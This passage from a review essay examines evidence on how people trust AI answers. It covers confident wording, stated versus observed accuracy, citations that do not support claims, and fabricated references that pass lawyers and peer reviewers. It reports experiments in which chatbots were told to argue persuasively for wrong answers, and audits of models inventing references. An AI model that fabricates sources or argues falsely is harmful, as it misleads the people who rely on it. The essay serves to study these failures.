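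Fluency, or how smoothly an answer reads, may matter more than any of these features, but it is the hardest to test because nearly all answers from current models are fluent. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. They also tended to mix up separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, much as Hosking and colleagues' annotators did. But the study did not compare fluent answers with clumsy versions of the same answers, and the tasks and grading methods changed between rounds. The evaluators may instead have missed errors because they were tired or because the later tasks were harder.

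### How often emphatic answers are wrong

Following a confident tone does little harm if confident answers are nearly always right. Rathi and colleagues tested how often they are right by giving three models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompting them to express how sure they were. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of its emphatically worded answers. Two versions of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, were wrong in 39% and 49% of theirs.

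The last column gives the estimated chance that an emphatic answer is wrong and a person relies on it. The researchers calculated this by multiplying the share of emphatic answers that were wrong by the rate at which their bilingual participants relied on emphatic wording. They tested reliance in four of the languages, leaving out Mandarin because the models hardly ever produced doubtful phrases in it.

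| Language | Reliance on emphatic wording | Emphatic GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Relied on and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Participants relied on emphatic wording more than on intermediate or doubtful wording in every language. But the same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge often in ordinary conversation, so they may learn less from a hedge about how sure someone is. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, and 59% of the phrases it used to indicate its confidence expressed doubt. A company that counted hedges would therefore overestimate how cautious the hedges made Japanese readers.

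The estimates in the last column are rough because they combine reliance on trivia answers that participants never saw with errors on exam questions, and assume that people would accept right and wrong emphatic answers equally often. The reliance figures also depend on the setting. Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on answers with English openings of this kind nearly 90% of the time, but the bilingual participants did so only 66% of the time, possibly because the phrases or the people differed.

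GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it was emphatic, and the Llama models showed no significant difference. By Bayes' rule, emphasis from these models should hardly have changed a checker's belief. Evidence conflicts on whether models' confidence is generally worth following. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5's reported confidence did not correlate significantly with its accuracy (−0.09). But *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that language models judged their own accuracy about as well as people judge theirs, and that both tended to be overconfident. Both studies examined reported confidence, which may not match the tone of models' ordinary answers.

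None of the experiments on people described here used a model released in 2026. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments with ChatGPT-style answers. They would vary the answers' confidence, depth of explanation and accuracy, and measure participants' trust and physical responses, but the proposal has no results yet.

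## Does expressed confidence affect trust more than accuracy does?

How sure an AI sounds can affect trust more than how accurate it is when people checking its claims can't see its accuracy. Once they know its record, the record has more effect on whether they accept its answers. Anyone who claims that confidence matters more than accuracy therefore needs to specify whether the checker can't see the AI's accuracy, is told it in advance, or observes it over time. Several of the relevant experiments expressed the AI's confidence as a number, such as 80%, rather than through its tone.

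### When accuracy is hidden

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of confidence by keeping an AI's accuracy at 70% and changing only the confidence scores it displayed. The 126 participants identified cities from photographs, with three options for each. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence score, and then made a final choice. They were never told whether they or the AI had been right. Depending on the group, the AI's scores averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (about right) or 80% (overconfident).

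| Average confidence score | Advice that participants adopted | Increase in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9% |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2% |

Participants followed the AI's advice much more often when its confidence scores were higher, although the advice was equally good in all three groups. They benefited most from the AI when its scores matched its accuracy. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. The three groups gave the AI similar trust ratings, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the effect on how often participants followed its advice.

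This experiment shows that confidence can change what people do even when accuracy stays the same. Because accuracy never varied, it cannot show that confidence matters more than accuracy. People who aren't told how accurate a model is could still be influenced by its accuracy if its wrong answers looked less plausible than its right ones, but the difference is often too slight to help. Steyvers and colleagues' participants, for example, could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

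Sometimes people have almost no evidence for judging whether an AI is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people read exchanges where a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Some participants saw only the AI's ordinary message, not the board. They accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could tell right placements from wrong ones no better than by guessing. The AI often described its piece vaguely or just repeated the instruction, so its messages gave little sign of an error.

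### When someone states the accuracy in advance

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied a model's confidence and accuracy in the same experiment. They hired 1,224 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and confidence score, made a final prediction and estimated the chance that the model was right.

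The researchers varied three features of the model:

- Its confidence scores were all between 0.5 and 0.8, or all between 0.8 and 1.
- Participants read that it had been right 60% or 90% of the time on earlier data.
- It got 11 or 19 of the first 20 predictions right. Participants learned this total only after the 20th prediction, and then made 20 more.

The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The first two columns of figures come from the groups whose model got 11 of the first 20 right. An asterisk marks effects that could plausibly be zero.

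| | Confidence, before the record was known | Stated accuracy, before | Confidence, after | Stated accuracy, after | Observed accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model was right | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Final answers that matched the model's | 0.12* | 0.17 | None found | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.15* | 0.17 | None found | 0.19 | 0.75 |
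| Self-reported trust | None found | 0.37 | None found | 0.10* | 0.77 |

Before participants knew the model's record, its confidence had a larger effect than its stated accuracy on how likely they thought it was to be right. High confidence raised their estimates by 7.2 percentage points, and high stated accuracy raised them by 2.7. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that part of the effect of confidence was anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Participants gave their estimates on the same 0-to-1 scale the model used for its confidence.

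Stated accuracy had a clearer effect than confidence on how much people said they trusted the model, but Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment does not establish that people gave it more weight when deciding whether to follow the model. In their supplementary analysis, the effect of stated accuracy on switching to the model's answer was statistically significant (p = 0.032) and the effect of confidence was not (p = 0.080), but the two effects were almost the same size (0.17 and 0.15).

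People can understand an AI's accuracy figure and still not use it well. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that familiar analogies can make the figure easier to understand without necessarily improving people's reliance on the AI.

### When people have seen the record

Once participants knew how many of the model's first 20 predictions were right, its accuracy had a large effect on switching (0.75) and on self-reported trust (0.77), while confidence had no detectable effect on either. This is the main evidence against the broad claim that people care more about confidence than accuracy. Confidence still affected what participants believed about individual predictions, but this change in belief did not affect their decisions.

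The record influenced people more than the quality of the predictions they were shown. In the second half, all groups saw the same 20 predictions, 16 of which were right. People who knew of a record of 19 correct out of 20 still followed the predictions more often than people who knew of a record of 11 out of 20. A high stated accuracy increased switching only when the observed record was also good.

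It was reasonable to treat the two models differently after seeing 20 predictions from each, although Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people rely too heavily on such a short record. A score of 19 out of 20 suggests a true accuracy of at least about 76%, while 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 34% to 74%.

The comparison also depends on how much the researchers varied each factor. The two records were 40 percentage points apart, whereas the ranges of confidence scores met at 0.8, and a wider gap in confidence might have had more effect. Each participant also saw either only fairly low scores or only high ones, so we can learn little from the results about how people respond when the same model is more confident in one answer than another. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted a model's recommendations more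 often when its confidence was high than when it was low. This did not improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases on which the model was unsure.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) also report that a model's performance matters most for trust, but that accurate confidence scores lead to higher trust when performance drops.

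### Advisors that were always right or always wrong

A chatbot can explain and defend a wrong answer, whereas speed-dating predictions come without arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice how accurate a chatbot is over five conversations. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got 49% right. They rated their confidence in each answer and then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each.

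The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and let it make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer, which was right for about half the students. After each conversation, students answered again and learned which answer was right.

Some students would have changed their minds anyway, so the researchers worked out how many would be expected to switch by chance. They assumed that a student who was completely unsure would switch half the time and one who was certain never would:

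chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

The fifth question was one that the student was unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%, so the expected rate was about 40%.

A second experiment repeated this with 128 students who got no feedback. The third, with 420 students, randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and dropped the advisor that was right half the time. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). On that question, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Half the groups held conversations, and the others saw only a hint that named an answer.

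The table shows how often the advisor persuaded students in the last conversation or with the last hint, grouped by how it had performed in the previous four.

| | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure students, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Experiment 2: unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
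| Experiment 3: confident students, feedback | 67% | – | 21% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: confident students, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: hint only, feedback | 25% | – | 6% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: hint only, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% | 3% |

Students who got feedback relied less on an advisor that had been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. At the point measured in the third experiment, both advisors were arguing for a wrong answer. The false acceptance rate was 48% for the bad advisor and 38% for the one that had been right every time before, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

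Feedback didn't fully protect unsure students either. In the first experiment, those whose advisor had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its last answer. Students in the second experiment estimated that the always-right advisor made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, yet they were equally willing to follow both. In both experiments, students could recognize an unreliable advisor and still be willing to follow it.

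A fourth experiment used GPT-5 as well as human advisors and gave everyone feedback. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. Students in the earlier experiments had also relied heavily on the advisors from the start. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they learn of errors, rather than gaining trust as the systems give right answers.

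Whether the advisor's claim was true made little difference to how often people believed it. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model persuaded students of 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, a gap that was not significant. The second experiment also found no advantage for true answers in the last conversation. In the fourth, GPT-5 persuaded participants of 78% of true answers and 63% of false ones, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06).

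These experiments show that people often fail to account for accuracy they cannot see, but the researchers did not vary how sure the advisor sounded, so the results do not show whether confidence affects trust more than accuracy does. Conversations persuaded people more than hints did, which could be due to the arguments, the length of the messages, the tone or the back-and-forth. The researchers also told the models to persuade people of an assigned answer, which a chatbot making an ordinary mistake does not have. The students earned nothing for being right and might have checked more carefully if they had.

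### After a confident error

People who learn that a confident answer was wrong may trust the AI less for a long time. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Players saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

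One group played 60 rounds of a betting game in which the AI's high confidence scores usually went with right answers. A second group played the same kind of game, but after the tenth round the AI gave five wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% to 100%. This group later bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. A third group saw five right answers with low scores instead, which also lowered their bets, but by less. After the unusual answers, players earned about 4.0 cents per round if they had seen confident errors, 4.2 if they had seen right answers with low scores, and 5.2 if they had seen neither.

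In a further test, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. One error had no clear effect on bets. Bets fell with three errors and again with five, then levelled off. Players' earnings over the later rounds continued to fall, from 207 cents with no errors to 158 with five and 118 with nine.

Players who saw five errors relearned how to read the scores. After the 40th round, they judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the 92% for players who had seen none, but they still bet less, averaging 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. Players could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet suggests they were unsure how to read the AI rather than that they rejected its answer.

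It is less clear how much of the damage came from the confidence and how much from the errors. Players who saw five confident errors in a row also saw more errors overall than the comparison group, and no group saw five errors in a row with low confidence scores. In Tenney's experiments with fictional eyewitnesses, an error hurt a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. Those results suggest that confidence adds to the damage, but they concern people rather than AI.

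People can lose too much trust in an AI after a bad result. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally grew as people saw an AI perform accurately. Trust fell when people had trusted the AI and ended up with a worse prediction than their own, even though the AI was better than people on average. Their next predictions also tended to be worse.

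Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a second experiment with another 126 people, in which they told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and gave them feedback during the practice tasks. About three quarters of participants now recognised a miscalibrated AI. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice than those in the first experiment had, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

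Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions also fell, from an average rating of 5.0 to 4.4. It should have risen, because an underconfident AI is right more often than its confidence scores suggest. Participants seem to have treated any fault in the scores as a reason to doubt the answers. The experiment combined feedback with an explicit statement about calibration, so it is unclear which one participants were reacting to.

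### The checker's own confidence

A checker compares the AI's answer with her own, so her confidence in her own answer matters too. In all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people were harder to persuade when they had been more confident in their first answer. This helps to explain why, across the first two experiments, advisors persuaded 84% of students when they were unsure of their answers, but 42% when they were confident and right.

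People's confidence in their first answer also seems to determine whether the truth has an advantage. The researchers pooled the first and last conversations with AI from all four experiments. They estimated that the AI would persuade about 82% of people who were 50% confident in a right answer, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. For wrong answers, the figures were 83% and 77%, so confidence protected right answers more than wrong ones. The advantage appeared only in conversations, perhaps because a false claim is easier to catch when someone has to argue for it. Bare hints were about equally persuasive whether they were true or false.

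But people's own confidence was a poor guide to whether they needed the advice. Students and other participants were at least 90% confident in 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. A person who keeps her first answer only when she feels sure would still keep many errors, and most people consult an AI about things they are unsure of.

Using an AI can itself change how confident people feel. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a team retreat. In a study of 200 people, those who asked for an AI's plan tended to be less confident in themselves and more confident in AI. In another, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received the plan, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

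Participants gave these ratings right after submitting each plan, before anyone had judged its quality. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who chose to use the AI's plans wrote more detailed plans of their own but tended to overlook the missing step. They had become more confident even though they had no evidence that the advice was complete.

### Finding out who was right

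Accuracy outweighs expressed confidence mainly when checkers learn soon afterwards who was right. Seeing the total number of correct predictions after 20 predictions was enough to make Rechkemmer and Yin's participants largely disregard the model's confidence when deciding whether to follow it. Without such feedback, Li's participants followed higher confidence scores that were uninformative, and Jones's students followed an advisor that had been wrong every time.

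Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback may be unusual outside experiments. The results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear, and they depend on many other things. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. A programmer may find out within a minute that an AI's code doesn't run, but the history graduate who approves an answer about two drugs will probably never hear what happened to a patient who took them.

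Feedback may also make people more likely to accept a reliable AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, among students who held conversations, feedback reduced the share who accepted a wrong answer from the always-wrong advisor from 48% to 21%, but the share who accepted one from the always-right advisor was 67% with feedback and 38% without. Averaged over the two advisors, the false acceptance rate was about the same with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). Students had learned which advisor to believe, but not how to recognise a wrong answer. Knowing which advisor to believe is still usually useful, because an advisor with a good record will seldom be wrong, whereas the experiment made such an advisor wrong every time on the last question.

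## Do citations make people trust claims that the sources do not support?

A person who will never get feedback on an AI's answer can still open the sources it cites. If she doesn't, the citations are only a cue that the answer may be reliable. In experiments, people trusted AI answers more when they had citations, and in the largest experiment the increase was about the same whether the links were good or bad. But these experiments did not measure how often people accepted false claims.

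Lawyers and other professionals have failed to notice fabricated references, which name works that don't exist. An unsupported citation, which refers to a real source that does not support the claim, is harder to detect because the reader must find the relevant passage and compare it with what the AI wrote.

### How often the sources support the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. They used questions from a set of 130 and checked whether each cited link worked. A language model then judged whether the page matched the claim's topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows five of the 11 commercial models, including the best and the worst at citing pages that supported their claims.

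| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Readers who clicked a link only to check that the page was on topic would usually have been satisfied, even though the pages failed to support between 23% and 61% of the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic.

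The audit may overstate the problem because its software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, whereas a reader might take it to cover only the last one. The researchers also checked only 50 to 100 of the language model's judgements by hand. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher citation accuracy from another audit, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. That audit used a benchmark that supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. On a different benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The rate therefore depends heavily on the system and on how auditors count, but citations were not fully reliable in any of these audits.

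Models that cite sources more often are not necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses to news questions and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. This compares different models, so it doesn't show whether one model's cited answers are more accurate than its uncited ones. Like a uniformly confident tone, citations in nearly every answer don't help a checker decide which ones to doubt.

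### Valid, random and broken citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people recruited online to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. ChatGPT answered each question in up to three sentences, the researchers added zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw "valid" citations, which were top results from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer and did not necessarily support it. Others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

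Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The increase from zero to one citation was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The analysis by Ding and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that citations raised trust "even when the citations were random". In their regression, which adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, having citations added 0.39 points to trust and having random ones subtracted 0.27. This implies that answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The only direct comparison covers random citations that participants inspected. Answers with these citations averaged 7.55, compared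 with 7.73 for answers without citations, and this difference could also be chance (p = 0.38).

It is also unclear why participants trusted random citations less than valid ones. Both kinds appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants could see a web address only by hovering over the number, which they did for about a tenth of the answers. Even if those who looked noticed that the links were irrelevant, their ratings were not low enough to reduce the group's average by 0.27. The people who got random citations may have been slightly less trusting to begin with. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are.

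*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In this preregistered experiment, a representative sample of 4,927 US adults read Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see reference links, and varied whether the links in each answer were accurate or were broken, invalid or invented. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed.

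Links raised trust in the answers and made people more willing to share them, with no detectable difference between good and bad links. Li and Aral compared the two kinds within the same people, so a more trusting group cannot explain the result. The effect was statistically significant on only three of the nine questions (inflation, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI), and it was stronger among people without a college degree.

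The answers had the same text with valid links as with invalid ones. The experiment therefore shows that people's trust did not depend on whether the links were valid, but it does not show that invalid links made people believe something false. References did not make people less attentive, since participants who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw AI answers without them.

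### Do people prefer more citations or better ones?

People who compare two answers also tend to choose the one with more citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a website where people could put their own questions to AI systems that search the web. Users saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025.

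They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength score based on how often its answers win. They then added features of the answers, such as length or number of citations:

log(chance that A wins ÷ chance that B wins) = strength of A − strength of B + β × (feature of A − feature of B)

The coefficient β measures how strongly users favoured answers with more of a feature, after adjusting for each system's general quality. It was 0.21 for the number of citations and 0.33 for length, with both features standardised.

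The researchers had a language model open the pages cited in about 800 conversations and judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. People tended to prefer answers with more supported claims (coefficient 0.29), but they favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). On the usual log-odds scale, either coefficient would give an answer that was one unit higher on that measure about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The number of contradicted claims had no significant effect.

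Miroyan and co-authors conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. But they describe their analysis as purely correlational, and other explanations are possible. Users may have preferred fuller answers, which tend to make more claims and so have more citations of both kinds. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the source was loosely related to the claim, or the claim went slightly beyond it. A user who opened such a page might not have objected.

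Users did seem to respond to where citations came from, tending to favour answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. After reading some of the rejected answers, the researchers suggest that the Wikipedia articles were too broad or out of date for the question.

Researchers who compared scientific answers seem to have wanted fewer citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two sets of comparisons. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators with PhD-level training. In both, the judges had access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured with Shannon entropy, where 0 means every citation is to the same paper and 2 means, for example,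 that the citations are divided equally among four papers.

The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, for each standard deviation by which it exceeds its rival on a feature. An asterisk marks an effect that could plausibly be zero.

| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
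| Mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2* | +21.4 |

A mismatched citation is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. A careful reader can spot a mismatch without opening any of the sources. The penalty for mismatches therefore shows that the judges looked at the references, but not that they caught unsupported claims, which Hou and colleagues did not measure.

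Expertise could explain why these judges differed from Search Arena's users. Li and Aral found that references had less effect on graduates, which fits this idea, but the graduates' trust still rose or fell for reasons unrelated to scientific training. No one has had experts and lay users judge the same cited answers.

Access to sources is a weaker explanation. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment could click the links and still trusted answers with bad links as much as answers with good ones. Judges can also penalise long citation lists without access to the sources. Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same SciArena answers without that access, and one penalised extra citations far more than the researchers did (−12.8 points).

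The tasks also differed. In SciArena, the two competing models worked from the same set of retrieved papers, so extra citations often added no new evidence. In Search Arena, each system did its own web search, so a longer list of sources could indicate a more thorough search.

The most important difference may be how the researchers counted citations. If one answer cites five papers once each and another cites the same five papers three times each, both have the same variety of sources, but the first has 5 citations and the second has 15. Hou and colleagues held variety constant, so their negative result for the number of citations largely concerns repeated citations of the same sources. Search Arena's count did not separate variety from repetition, so answers with more citations there probably also drew on more sources. Both groups of voters may have liked answers that drew on many sources.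 Analysing both sets of votes with the same measures would help to settle this.

### How often people look at the sources

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study moved the mouse over citations to see their web addresses in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. The study counted this as checking, but it did not involve reading the cited page, so the figure overstates how much participants verified. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked them in this way at least once. The share was 58% among those shown five citations per answer and 25% among those shown one, perhaps partly because the mouse is more likely to cross one of five citations by accident.

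Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this correlation as people checking answers they already doubted, but people may instead have lost trust because of what they saw when they checked. Those who inspected a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less. This suggests that finding an irrelevant link had little lasting effect on trust, though it doesn't show how the link affected their trust in the answer they had just checked.

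People also rarely click on cited sources in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to Google results pages with an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows with some search results. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

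Many searches are about things that hardly matter, so a low click rate doesn't prove misplaced trust. But people also seem to check little when someone asks them to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate, but did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is too small to give reliable rates, and students might have felt able to judge some answers for themselves, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

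Citations can help people who check them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments in which citations that let readers inspect how a claim about data was derived tended to help them judge its accuracy.

### Appeals to authority without a link

An AI can also mention "research" or "experts" without giving a source the user can open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how often this happens in 489,283 exchanges, each made up of an AI's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

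Biswas and Lin searched these answers for set phrases that invoke an outside authority and found them in 31.9%, while 1.33% included an explicit web address. A small manual check suggested that only about 67% of the phrase matches were genuine. Correcting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the rate for web addresses.

In the records from Perplexity, an AI search engine, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no web address or other source attached. For some of these answers, users may have seen sources on screen that were lost when the conversation was saved, so the 1.33% is a poor estimate of how often users had a link to open.

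Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the users' next messages into three groups. Users were "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if they carried on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

A user's next message shows what they said to the AI, but not what they did elsewhere or believed. Users who opened a source and found that it supported the claim would count as accepting it, as would those who never looked and those who privately disbelieved the answer but moved on. Someone who found an error in the source might appear as a challenger, with no record of where the correction came from. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the user is only asking the same system that made the claim. People who left without replying are not in the data,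 and they may include both those who were fully satisfied and those who went to look for a better answer.

Biswas and Lin found more checking and challenging, relative to accepting, after answers with web addresses. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. One would expect less of both if appeals to authority discouraged questions. But the finding doesn't show that links make people more critical, because an AI may give more links on disputed subjects, or when a sceptical user has already asked for them.

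Some users also questioned answers much more often than others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common when users had started by asking for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for help with writing (5.2%).

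## How do fabricated references get past professional checkers?

Looking up a fabricated reference usually exposes it, because the work doesn't exist. But lawyers have filed such references in court, expert reviewers have passed them in scientific papers, and a consulting firm has delivered them to a government, in most cases apparently without anyone looking them up.

### How a model invents a reference

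A language model writes a reference as it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces invented content partly to training that favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text. The reference to a famous paper appears many times in the training data, so the likely words are also the right ones. For an obscure paper, the model may combine a surname common in the field, a title made of the field's usual terms and the name of a well-known journal. References follow a strict format, which makes them easy to imitate.

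In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the results fit this account. The share of invented references rose with the publication year the model gave, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. In repeated runs, the most frequent references were to famous papers, while the invented ones tended to change. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature and generally made up new ones. A list of known fakes would therefore be of little use to a checker.

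Invented references often carry the names of real, prominent researchers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched authors named in non-existent references to real researchers' profiles where they could. These researchers had 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A reader who knows the field may recognise a name and see no reason to check the reference.

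Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In 66 of them, the main fault was that the authors, title and publication details were all invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, for example by crediting real researchers with a paper they never wrote. In 33 of the 100, a main or secondary fault was a real link or preprint number that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked to see whether the link worked would have found a real article.

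Ansari suggests that reviewers judge a reference by whether the title suits the field, whether they recognise the names and whether the link works. This is plausible, but Ansari inferred it from the references and did not observe any reviewers. Ansari also reports that every fake combined at least two kinds of fault, but the method guaranteed that result because Ansari gave each reference both a primary and a secondary category.

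Identifiers can also expose a fabricated reference. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, checked 300 references that three models produced on the intensive care of brain injuries and diseases. Of the 85 wholly invented references, about 54% had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others, and only three had one that resolved correctly. But a missing identifier is weak evidence of fabrication, because only 46 of the roughly 102 references without one were wholly invented. A checker who rejected them all would have been wrong more often than right.

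### How often models invent references

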